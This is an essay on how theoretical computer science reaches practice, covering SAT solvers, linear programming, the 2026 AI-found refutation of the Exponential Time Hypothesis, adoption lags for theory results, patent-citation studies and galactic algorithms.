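Moshe Vardi objects that worst-case theory neither explains nor predicts the success of SAT solvers. His 2016 letter, *The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions*, makes the wider complaint that people mistake theoretical bounds for facts about practice. One of his examples was graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. László Babai had just found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for it, and news reports called the algorithm efficient. According to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Vardi called that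 view "simply ignorant of the reality of algorithmic engineering". Babai agreed that existing programs almost always solve the problem extremely well, and predicted that his own methods could never match them.

Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists must start from assumptions because they can't yet prove that problems like SAT are hard. He thought the exaggeration came mostly from journalists and was acceptable in return for public interest. He has also pointed out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about, because it only means that every fast method fails on some inputs.

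A stronger reply is that theory explains some of the solvers' failures. Each learned clause follows from earlier clauses by a simple rule called resolution, so when a clause-learning solver reports that a formula has no solution, it has in effect produced a resolution proof. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof is exponentially long for formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. With 30 pigeons and 29 holes, the formula has only 870 variables and is obviously false, but a plain clause-learning solver can't prove that in any practical amount of time. Solvers can prove it quickly only with methods beyond resolution, such as counting or exploiting symmetry.

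That leaves the main part of Vardi's complaint unanswered. Researchers have proposed many measures of what makes industrial formulas easy, such as how far they split into loosely connected parts, but none reliably predicts how long a solver will take. Engineers still have to run a solver to find out whether it can handle a new kind of formula.

### Linear programming

Theory has had more success in explaining linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Suppose a factory earns $3 per unit of product x and $2 per unit of product y. It can make at most 4 units, including at most 3 of x. The possible plans form a region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and one of the corners is always a best plan.

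George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to neighboring corner until no neighbor is better. Here it can go from (0, 0) to (3, 0), which earns 9 dollars, and then to (3, 1), which earns 11. It stops there because the remaining neighbor, (0, 4), earns only 8. In practice the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of limits. Companies kept using the method even after 1972, when Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n unknowns on which Dantzig's version visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about 10¹⁵ corners for 50 unknowns.

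In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method, the ellipsoid method, always takes polynomial time. It encloses the possible solutions in a stretched ball and tests the center. If the center breaks one of the limits, the method discards the half of the ball on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a new ball. The new ball is only slightly smaller. With n unknowns, each step multiplies the volume by about

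e^(−1/(2n))

With 1,000 unknowns, the method needs nearly 1,400 steps to halve the volume. To locate every unknown ten times more precisely, it has to shrink the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 4.6 million steps. The simplex method typically solves a whole problem of that size in a few thousand steps. Theorists used Khachiyan's theorem to show that many other problems are in P, but the method was too slow to replace simplex.

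Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a method in 1984 that was polynomial and fast. It moves through the interior of the region instead of along its edges. AT&T was selling a system based on it by 1988, and commercial solvers now offer both simplex and interior methods. In 1986 Philip Gill and colleagues showed that Karmarkar's method was closely related to "barrier" methods from the 1960s, which most researchers had abandoned. So engineers could have had a similar method without complexity theory. But the search for a practical polynomial method gave Karmarkar a goal, and his result led people to take the older methods seriously again.

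An explanation for the simplex method came in 2001, 54 years after Dantzig invented it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, which judges a method by

the maximum, over all inputs x, of the average of T(x + σg)

where T is the running time, g is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. An adversary still picks the input, but chance then alters it slightly. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this quantity is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Inputs like Klee and Minty's are therefore fragile, and small errors in the data almost always destroy them.

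The explanation is incomplete because most of the numbers in a real linear program are exact zeros, which noise would change, and because commercial solvers use different versions of simplex from the one analyzed. It also came too late to affect whether anyone used simplex, but it gave theorists a way to study other algorithms that work better than their worst case suggests.

### Faster algorithms or faster computers

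Several people have tried to separate improvements in solvers from improvements in hardware. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers, compared linear programming in 1988 and 2004. Martin Grötschel reported that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020, including those for integer programming, where some unknowns must be whole numbers.

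| Comparison | Speed-up from algorithms | Speed-up from hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 3,300 | 1,600 | 5.3 million |
| One planning model, 1988–2003 (Grötschel) | 43,000 | 1,000 | 43 million |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Integer programming, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Grötschel's figures, which advocates of theory like to quote, describe a single model, and the averages are much less dramatic. Koch and colleagues note that their figures understate algorithmic progress because they exclude problems that the old solvers could not finish.

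"Algorithms" here means every improvement in the software, including better ways to store data and simplify a problem before solving it. Some of the gain came from old theory. In 1958 Ralph Gomory showed how to add limits, called cuts, that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. For decades most researchers thought Gomory's cuts were useless in practice because of rounding errors and slow progress. In the mid-1990s Egon Balas, Gérard Cornuéjols and colleagues found that the cuts work well if a solver adds many at once and combines them with a search. The commercial solver CPLEX included them by 1999, about 41 years after Gomory's result. Integer programming is NP-complete, so this is another case in which persistence with exact methods succeeded.

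### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, SAT might have an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the version in which each clause has at most three entries. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

2^(cn)

steps on some formulas with n variables. Trying every assignment corresponds to c = 1. The applied mathematician John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, which corresponds to c = 0.69. For 100 variables, that reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹. Later algorithms lowered c further, but ETH implied that they would never get it arbitrarily close to zero.

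The strong version, SETH, is the hypothesis that as clauses are allowed more entries, the best possible algorithms come closer and closer to needing 2ⁿ steps.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

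n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for every c above zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn. The algorithm works for any fixed number of entries per clause, and it counts the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

An AI system at Anthropic independently found a similar result. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Both companies also produced machine-checked proofs in Lean. Anthropic's paper cites three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems to have little to do with logic.

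People then worked to make the result understandable. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked the theorist Ryan Williams to lead the outside study of its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the group prepared a clearer one before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days.

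Kintali's version starts with sparsification, which splits a formula into a limited number of formulas with relatively few clauses each. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed this method in the 1990s to show that ETH was a sound starting point for other results. Later steps limit how many clauses each variable appears in and use interpolation, which recovers a function from some of its values, just as two points determine a line.

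### Conditional results that lost support

Theorists had used ETH and SETH to argue that many known algorithms were close to the best possible. Their theorems are still valid, but the assumptions are now known to be false, so the theorems no longer show that any problem is hard. Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true.

At least one of the conclusions is false. Under ETH, finding the largest clique in a network of n people takes exponential time in n. But that problem can be written as a formula with one variable for each person, a clause for each pair who aren't friends, and extra variables, proportional in number to n, that count the clique's members. The new algorithm beats the supposed limit when applied to that formula.

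For other problems, translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables for a faster 3-SAT algorithm to help. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through n cities, and the best known algorithm takes about 2ⁿ steps. A natural translation has a variable for each pair of a city and a position on the tour, or 10,000 variables for 100 cities. Even a large speedup on a formula of that size doesn't improve on 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Fortnow reports that the new algorithm yields no improvement for this problem.

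The best-known consequence of SETH concerned edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The standard method fills in a table, which takes about 10¹² steps for two texts of a million letters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a substantially faster exact method, such as one that takes n^1.9 steps for texts of n letters, would refute SETH. Their theorem is no longer evidence that such a method is impossible. But in 2016 Amir Abboud and colleagues derived a similar result from a weaker assumption about more complicated formulas, and the new algorithm doesn't contradict that assumption.

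It is hard to find an engineering choice that depended on either hypothesis. Biologists began comparing DNA sequences with approximate programs such as BLAST by 1990, nine years before ETH and 25 before Backurs and Indyk's theorem, because the exact method was too slow for large databases. Cryptographers set key sizes by the speed of known attacks. Some researchers proposed cryptographic puzzles whose difficulty would follow from assumptions like SETH, but Bitcoin and other large systems use hash functions instead. The two hypotheses mainly affected theorists, by giving them a reason to work on fast approximations of edit distance instead of exact methods.

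### The new algorithm in practice

The fraction in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and ¾ for 2⁶⁴ variables. It reaches ½ only at 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables, not far below the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The actual constants make this much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, this galactic algorithm is therefore slower than the one from 1985. Later versions may have better constants, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat clause learning in practice.

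The refutation also shows that experts' confidence in an unproved assumption may be a poor guide. In his 2016 reply to Vardi, Fortnow named SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture as strong assumptions that nobody was likely to disprove soon. Ten years later, SETH had been disproved and the Unique Games Conjecture had been proved. The Unique Games Conjecture says, roughly, that for a certain kind of puzzle it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish instances in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI proved it, with a Lean version, as one of the 372 open problems in the company's early October announcement.

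That proof strengthened other conditional results, including one about vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point at one end or the other. A simple method repeatedly takes an uncovered link and chooses both its ends. It never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary, because any solution needs at least one end of each of those links. Theorists had shown that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor substantially below two if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. With the conjecture proved, this result now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

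P versus NP is still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm and nobody has a promising approach. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's forecast amounts to a claim about what people could achieve in centuries. This is a good objection, especially since Fortnow admits he didn't foresee how soon AI would find proofs by itself. The effect of an answer on engineers would depend largely on its details. A proof that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to use, and existing SAT solvers would run as fast as before if P ≠ NP were proved.

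## How long the path to practice took

Fourteen results from learning theory, cryptography, interactive proofs, verification, type theory and complexity theory have dates clear enough to compare. A dash means the first use has no clear date. Logics and type systems count as definitions.

| Result | Theory date | First use | Wide use | Lag in years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomory's cuts | 1958 | 1990s | 1999 | 41 | Algorithm |
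| Hoare's rules for programs | 1969 | 1998 | 2017 | 48 | Definition |
| VC theorems (support vector machines) | about 1970 | – | early 2000s | about 30 | Proof of possibility |
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1980s | 1995 | 19 | Algorithm |
| Milner's types (Java generics) | 1978 | – | 2004 | 26 | Definition |
| Model checking | 1981 | 1990s | about 1998 | 17 | Algorithm |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2016 | 2025 | up to 40 | Definition |
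| Linear logic (Rust) | 1987 | 2015 | 2021 | 34 | Definition |
| Boosting | 1989 | 2001 | 2015 | up to 26 | Proof of possibility |
| OAEP | 1994 | – | 1998 | 4 | Algorithm |
| Memory regions (Rust) | 1994 | 2015 | 2021 | 27 | Definition |
| Clause learning in SAT solvers | 1996 | about 2001 | 2008 | 12 | Algorithm |
| Separation logic | 2001 | by 2013 | 2015 | 14 | Definition |
| Learning with errors | 2005 | 2022 | 2024 | 19 | Algorithm |

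The median lag is 26 years, and the range is 4 to 48.

The median depends heavily on which result we count from. Support vector machines also needed the 1992 paper that added kernels, and XGBoost needed Friedman's method from 2001. Zero-knowledge proofs needed the efficient encodings that led to Pinocchio in 2013, and Gomory's cuts needed the discovery, around 1995, that they work well when many are added at once. If we count from the later result in these four cases, the median falls to 15.5 years.

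The table omits impossibility proofs such as Cook's theorem because they have no date of wide use, and Karmarkar's method for linear programming because it is unclear when the method became common.

### Redwine and Riddle's estimate

The best-known estimate of such lags is 18 years, plus or minus three, from William Riddle's 1984 software engineering article *The Magic Number Eighteen Plus or Minus Three*. A year later, Samuel Redwine and Riddle published a fuller study of 14 technologies, at a time when the US Department of Defense was worried that new software methods took too long to reach its projects. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) lists the technologies they studied, which included whole fields such as compiler construction and formal verification, ideas such as structured programming, an Air Force regulation, and products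 such as the Unix operating system.

Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases:

1. Basic research: people investigate ideas and identify the problem.
2. Concept formulation: the ideas circulate, and someone publishes a solution to part of the problem.
3. Development and extension: people try the technology out and extend it into a general solution.
4. Internal exploration: the developers apply it to real problems.
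5. External exploration: people outside the original group do the same.
6. Popularization: the technology spreads, with milestones at 40 and 70 percent of its potential users.

They found that a technology typically took 15 to 20 years to become ready for popularization. The mean was 17 years; the fastest case took 11 and the slowest took 23. Later readers of the study disagree about where the 23 years start. Pfleeger starts them at concept formulation, while Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, starts them at basic research.

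Pfleeger also criticizes the study's loose definition of "technology". A regulation and a research field are hard to compare, and most of the 14 technologies have little to do with theorems. The study's mean of 17 years is therefore only a rough check on the table's median of 26. The 17 years also end earlier, when a technology is ready to spread rather than when it has spread.

### The "tire tracks" reports

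The second long-running source is a diagram nicknamed "tire tracks", which shows university research, industrial research and products as parallel timelines. It first appeared in the National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995). For a dozen major innovations, such as computer graphics and networking, the report found that 10 to 15 years had passed between research and commercial use. It predicted that the process "will continue to take 10 to 15 years".

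The National Academies were less confident in later editions. By 2020 they had concluded that the time from research to commercial effect varies widely, and that it is hard to predict which research will reach the market quickly. Some results had to wait for cheaper components, for people to learn how to design products around them, or for a way to sell them.

Theory fits awkwardly into these reports. The 2012 edition, the National Academies' *Universities, Industry, and Government*, calls research on the foundations of computing "equally important" in its main text but leaves it out of the diagram. The 2020 edition has a track for theory and programming languages, but fills it mostly with languages and programming tools and lists public-key encryption under security.

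An appendix to the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) lists algorithms that had economic effects. One is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each winner pays for the loss that their winning causes the other bidders. The appendix describes it as university research that emerged in 2000 and says it had a major effect on online advertising. But the auction is named for papers that Vickrey, Clarke and Groves published in 1961, 1971 and 1973, so counting from 2000 leaves out about four decades.

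The diagram is also used to argue for funding. In 2025 Beth Mynatt, a dean at Northeastern University, used it in a keynote on federally funded research, according to the Computing Community Consortium. The computer scientist Mark Hill wrote in 2016 that readers of the diagram should ask whether American leadership in these industries would have emerged without the research. The diagram can't settle that question, because it shows only that the research came first. The 1995 report says that some public programs led to no clear outcome even after many years, but it doesn't say how many.

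### Parity-check codes

Three more cases show how much lags can vary. The slowest is Gallager's low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which he published in 1963.

A parity check is a rule that certain bits must add up to an even number. Suppose a message has six bits, a to f, and the rules are that a + b + d, b + c + e and a + c + f are all even. A receiver gets a = 1, c = 0, d = 0 and f = 1 but loses b and e. The receiver can use the first rule to work out that b = 1, and then the second to work out that e = 1. The third rule involves only bits that arrived, so the receiver can use it to check them.

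"Low density" means that each rule involves only a few bits, however long the message is. Real receivers get doubtful bits as well as missing ones, so the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between the bits and the rules, often dozens of times, on blocks of thousands of bits. By contrast, Costello and Forney note that the decoder for a rival family, the Reed–Muller codes, used simple majority votes, which suited the machines of the 1960s.

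LDPC codes came into use around 2000, after their rediscovery. In 2003, 40 years after Gallager published them, the designers of the satellite television standard DVB-S2 chose them over turbo codes.

### Differential privacy

Organizations that publish statistics about people want to avoid revealing anything about one person. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave this aim a precise definition. A program M that publishes statistics is ε-differentially private if

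Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. If ε is small, anyone who sees the output learns almost nothing about whether a particular person's data was in the dataset, or what it contained.

A survey about tax evasion can meet the definition with coin flips. Each person flips a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of those probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of the population evades tax.

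Stanley Warner proposed the randomized response survey in 1965, and the National Academies trace research on protecting privacy by altering data to Purdue University in 1980. The new definition, differential privacy, measures the protection and lets an organization add up the privacy losses from several publications. Two releases, each with ε = 0.5, have a combined ε of at most 1.

The US Census Bureau used a version of differential privacy for a map of commuting in 2008. Apple built differential privacy into the iPhone's operating system in 2016, 10 years after the definition was published. The Bureau applied it to the 2020 census after its researchers showed they could reconstruct individual records from the tables published for 2010.

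### Consistent hashing

A website that spreads its files over ten servers needs a rule for finding them. A simple rule is to turn each file's name into a large number with a hash function, divide by 10 and use the remainder as the server's number. If the site adds an eleventh server, it has to divide by 11 instead. Only one file in 11 keeps its old server, so about 91 percent have to move.

David Karger, Tom Leighton, Daniel Lewin and colleagues at MIT published a better rule in 1997. It assigns servers and files to random points on a circle, and each file goes to the next server clockwise. A new server takes over only the files between itself and the server before it. An eleventh server would take over about 9 percent of the files on average.

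Leighton and Lewin founded Akamai in 1998 to deliver web pages for busy sites, and its service went on sale in 1999. Consistent hashing therefore took two years to reach practice. Without it, engineers would probably have had something equivalent at about the same time, since David Thaler and Chinya Ravishankar at the University of Michigan had described another solution in 1996.

These three cases bring the total to 17 results. The median is still 26 years, but the range widens to 2–48 years. Adding Reed–Solomon codes (20 years), polar codes (9) and Shannon's theorem (about 50) would lower the median to 23.

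### Why some results were faster

The fastest cases differ from the slowest mainly in that engineers could use the result more or less as published. Consistent hashing, OAEP, differential privacy and clause learning all ran on ordinary computers from the start. The six cases that took 30 years or more each lacked something essential. LDPC codes needed faster chips, Hoare's rules needed better tools, and the VC theorems needed an algorithm. Linear logic needed a programming language that people wanted to use. General zero-knowledge proofs and Gomory's cuts needed further research to become practical.

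The results that reached practice in less than 15 years generally had both a workable method and a user with a problem to solve. Gomory's cuts and LDPC codes had potential users but were impractical at first. Companies ignored Gomory's cuts for four decades, though they wanted to solve integer programs throughout, and LDPC codes went unused in the 1960s while Codex was selling other decoders. Public-key encryption and learning with errors were practical, but each took 19 years because nobody needed public-key encryption until online shopping arrived, or learning with errors until quantum computers became a serious concern.

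According to Locklear, Redwine and Riddle found that adoption is almost immediate when people already feel a crucial need, and that small extensions of existing technology spread quickly. OAEP, a small addition to RSA, fits both descriptions.

Other factors helped under narrower conditions:

- A public failure creates demand for a solution that already exists. OAEP was ready when Bleichenbacher's attack appeared, and model checkers could already handle some large designs when the Pentium error became public.
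- A researcher who builds the product can save years, as Leighton and Lewin did, and as O'Hearn and colleagues did with separation logic. But this doesn't replace demand. The inventors of RSA had a company by 1982, and it still took 13 more years for their method to become common.
- A standard can spread a method quickly, but writing one takes time. NIST took eight years to produce the one for ML-KEM.

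The lag also seems to depend on the type of result. The eight algorithms among the 17 results have a median lag of 18 years, compared with 27 for the seven definitions. This makes sense because after someone publishes a definition, someone else usually still has to invent a method that meets it. But with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

These explanations also benefit from hindsight. Most researchers in 1980 would have called Gomory's cuts a failed idea rather than a good idea that lacked one improvement. A short lag isn't always a good sign, either. OAEP became part of a standard before anyone noticed that its proof was invalid, and Pfleeger describes companies rushing to buy programming tools that soon disappeared from the market.

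### Results that are still waiting

An average of past lags is too low as a forecast, because it leaves out every result that has not yet reached practice. Suppose theorists publish ten results in 2000. Five come into wide use after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, four after 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, and one never does. A survey in 2026 finds five successes with an average lag of 15 years. A survey in 2060 also includes the four slower ones, which raises the average to about 28 years.

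It is better to record each result that has not yet reached practice as "more than 26 years" than to drop it. With those results included, only half of the ten had reached practice in the 2026 survey, so the median time for all ten must be at least 25 years.

Redwine and Riddle's study probably has this problem. Locklear's summary shows that only six of the 14 technologies had reached the final phase by 1985, and formal verification was among the eight that hadn't. A technology that hasn't reached that phase has no completed time to average, so the mean of 17 years presumably describes the faster ones.

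The same bias can make it seem that lags are getting shorter. Among the 17 results, the ten published before 1994 have a median lag of 32 years, and the seven published since then have a median of 12. But a result from 1994 can't have a lag of more than 32 years by 2026, and one from 2006 can't have a lag of more than 20. Any recent result that will take 40 years to reach practice is still missing from the list. Lags may have become shorter, but these figures can't show it.

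Some old results have yet to reach practice. Dependent types are 55 years old, but most programmers don't use them. The ellipsoid method for linear programming is 47 years old and will probably never be a common way to solve such problems. Nobody has a full list, but theorists have surely published more than 17 results of similar age that have yet to reach practice. If so, fewer than half of the results have reached practice, so nobody can yet know the median lag for all of them.

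## How much theory is ever used

The 17 results with known lags all reached practice, because a result needed a date of wide use to be counted. They show how long success takes but not how often it happens. If theorists published 34 results of similar importance over the same decades, half of them reached practice. If theorists published 1,700, one in a hundred did, and the list of 17 would look the same.

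Judging a field's usefulness from a list of its successes is an error known as selection on success. We can't tell from the six bodies of theory how often theory becomes useful, since most of them have a history worth telling only because something came of them. Popular histories of computing rarely mention the many algorithms that theorists designed in the 1980s for the PRAM, an idealized parallel computer in which any number of processors can reach a shared memory in one step. Nobody could build such a machine at scale, and few of the algorithms ran unmodified on real computers.

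The winners of the Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award are a sample of only successes. According to Florida State University's *ACM - Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award*, the award honors theoretical work with a "significant and demonstrable effect on the practice of computing". Winners include the inventors of public-key cryptography, model checking, AdaBoost, support vector machines and differential privacy, along with Karmarkar for linear programming and Bellare and Rogaway for provable security. The list is good evidence that theory can matter. But the award normally goes to one accomplishment a year, so the list would be about as long even if theorists had published ten times as many useless theorems.

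To estimate a rate, we need a list that someone compiled for another reason, such as all the papers in a database or all the problems in a set of textbooks.

### Patent citations

US patent applicants must disclose earlier work relevant to their invention, including scientific papers. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used the resulting citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million papers. If a patent cites a paper directly, the paper's distance is 1. If no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, its distance is 2, and so on.

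Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80 percent of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent, and that 61 percent of patents connect to an earlier paper. The mean delay was 6.7 years for papers that a patent cites directly and about 20 years for papers six steps away. These delays are shorter than the median lag of 26 years partly because a patent application can come long before an invention is widely used, and many patented inventions never are.

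The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because long chains of citations connect almost everything. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, give the share of all scientific papers that patents cite directly as 1.5 percent. Suppose patents picked those papers at random, and five later papers cited each paper. Following the citations forward three times from any paper would lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 others. The chance that patents missed the paper and all 155 of the others would be

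0.985¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.09

So about 91 percent of papers would be within four steps of a patent, even though the inventors had ignored what the papers said.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also report that 45.6 percent of papers in the category "Computer Science, Theory and Methods" connect to a patent. Those that do are at a mean distance of 2.49, about half the mean distance of 4.97 for mathematics.

The field's 45.6 percent and the overall 80 percent probably have different denominators, so the field may not be as far below average as it looks. The 80 percent leaves out papers that nobody has cited. The 45.6 percent probably includes them, since otherwise it would be strange for a field so close to patents to be so far below average. If 40 percent of the field's papers had no citations, 45.6 percent of all its papers would be 76 percent of the cited ones.

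The category is also too broad to measure the use of theorems, because Web of Science, the database used in the study, applies it to parallel computing, programming techniques and supercomputing as well as theory.

Direct citation is a stricter test than connection. Cao and colleagues measured direct citations to research in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and compared HCI with other fields.

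| Papers | Share that a patent cites directly |
|---|---|
| All science | 1.5% |
| Biomedicine | 7.7% |
| Leading venues in science overall | 9.7% |
| Leading venues in natural language processing | 11% |
| Four leading HCI venues | 20.1% |
| UIST, a conference on user interface technology | 60–80% over a 20-year period |

The share of papers cited by patents varies widely even within one field, and it is highest where researchers build devices and interfaces that a company could patent. Patents rarely cite theory papers in human-computer interaction (HCI), although "theory" there mostly means ideas about human behavior rather than theorems. The mean delay between an HCI paper and a patent that cites it is 10.5 years and rising.

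A citation in a patent doesn't show that the inventor used the paper. Patent examiners add some of the citations, and Arts and Melluso point out in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* that citations mainly serve to mark out a patent's legal scope. Cao and colleagues cite interviews with 36 inventors, who considered 44 percent of their patents' citations to science important or very important and another 34 percent background.

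Patents also miss much real use. Free software such as Lean spreads without patents. A programmer who learned about loop invariants from a textbook has no reason to cite Hoare's 1969 paper, and nobody can patent the decision not to look for a fast exact algorithm. These omissions probably affect theory more than most fields, because so much of it reaches engineers through teaching.

### Improvements to textbook algorithms

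In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) instead started with 57 textbooks, where they found 113 problems that the textbooks' writers considered important, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They then used 1,137 research papers to record each problem's first algorithm and every later one that improved the worst-case running time for large inputs.

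Algorithms for about half of the problems improved little or not at all. For 14 percent of the problems, they improved enough to transform how and where people could use them. With inputs of moderate size, algorithms for only 30 to 43 percent of the problems improved at least as much as computer hardware did. Algorithms improved more than hardware when the inputs were very large.

The first algorithm for a problem may already have been as good as possible, so a lack of improvement doesn't mean that the theory was useless. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) looked for proofs of the minimum time that each of the 113 problems requires. For 64 percent, the best known algorithm matched the proven minimum to within a constant factor. This also helps explain why progress has slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved the algorithms for 33 percent of the problems that existed at the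 time, compared with 7 percent in the 2010s.

Some of these limits depend on unproved assumptions. Liu relied on one, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), for maximum flow and edit distance, but removing those two problems would lower the 64 percent figure by less than two percentage points.

An improvement in theory may also make no difference in practice. One of Liu's examples is finding the best order in which to multiply a chain of matrices, which matters in compilers and databases. Suppose A is a 6 × 5 matrix, B is 5 × 8 and C is 8 × 4. Multiplying A by B first takes 432 multiplications in all, while multiplying B by C first takes 280. A chain of 100 matrices has about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible orders, too many to check. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole published a method that takes about n³ steps, or a million for 100 matrices. In the early 1980s T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced this to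 about n log n, or under a thousand. Godbole's method made the problem solvable, but Hu and Shing's saves only roughly a thousandth of a second more on a chain of 100 matrices, which is already longer than most programs will ever need.

Sherry and Thompson's measure can also be wrong in the other direction. Clause learning made SAT solvers useful to industry, but by this measure it isn't an improvement, because it didn't lower the worst-case running time. The refutation of ETH counts as a large improvement, although nobody can use the new algorithm.

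*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to memory, covering 118 problems and over 800 algorithms. For nearly 80 percent of the problems, no later algorithm's memory use grows more slowly with input size than the first algorithm's. There was usually little room for improvement, because the best algorithms for 84 percent of the problems need working memory at most proportional to the size of the input. The improvements that did occur outpaced gains in the speed of memory chips, which has risen by only about 3 percent a year since 2000.

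Rome and colleagues also found that only 14 percent of the papers introducing these algorithms had analyzed memory use, even though fetching data from memory often takes more time and energy than calculating with it. For 17 percent of the problems, no single algorithm is best in both time and memory, so a programmer who considers only running time may choose the wrong one. Theorists have mostly been improving running time, which is easy to analyze but isn't always what limits a real program.

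These studies measure how much algorithms improved, not how many people used them. They also only partly remove selection on success, because they start from textbooks, which tend to include problems that have already proved useful.

### Galactic algorithms

In *Galactic Algorithms*, Lipton and Regan (2010) coined the term "galactic algorithm" for an algorithm that runs faster than its alternatives only on inputs above some enormous size. We can calculate this crossover size if we know how the running times grow and how long each step takes.

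The usual way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n to the power log₂ 7, or n^2.807. But the usual method suits modern processors much better, because they can multiply several neighboring numbers at once. One reader of Lipton and Regan's post assumed that this makes each of its steps ten times as fast. Strassen's method then wins only if

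n^(3 − log₂ 7) > 10

which means that n has to be above about 155,000. A matrix of that size has 24 billion entries and takes up about 190 gigabytes.

Programmers can do much better by combining the two methods. Strassen's idea replaces eight multiplications of half-size matrices with seven but requires some extra additions. A program can do this once or twice and then use the fast standard method for the smaller matrices. This can help with matrices a few thousand wide, though often by 10 percent or less. Strassen's method is therefore not really galactic, and another reader suggested "continental". Later methods with lower exponents, beginning with the one Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in the 1980s, are galactic because their hidden constants are enormous.

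Lipton and Regan give four reasons to value galactic algorithms:

- They may contain techniques that people can use in other algorithms.
- Changes in computers may make them practical.
- Other researchers may improve them until they are practical.
- They may show that something people believed to be impossible is possible.

The PCP theorem fits the third reason, because research that began with impractically long proofs led to the short ones that blockchains use. The refutation of ETH fits the last reason.

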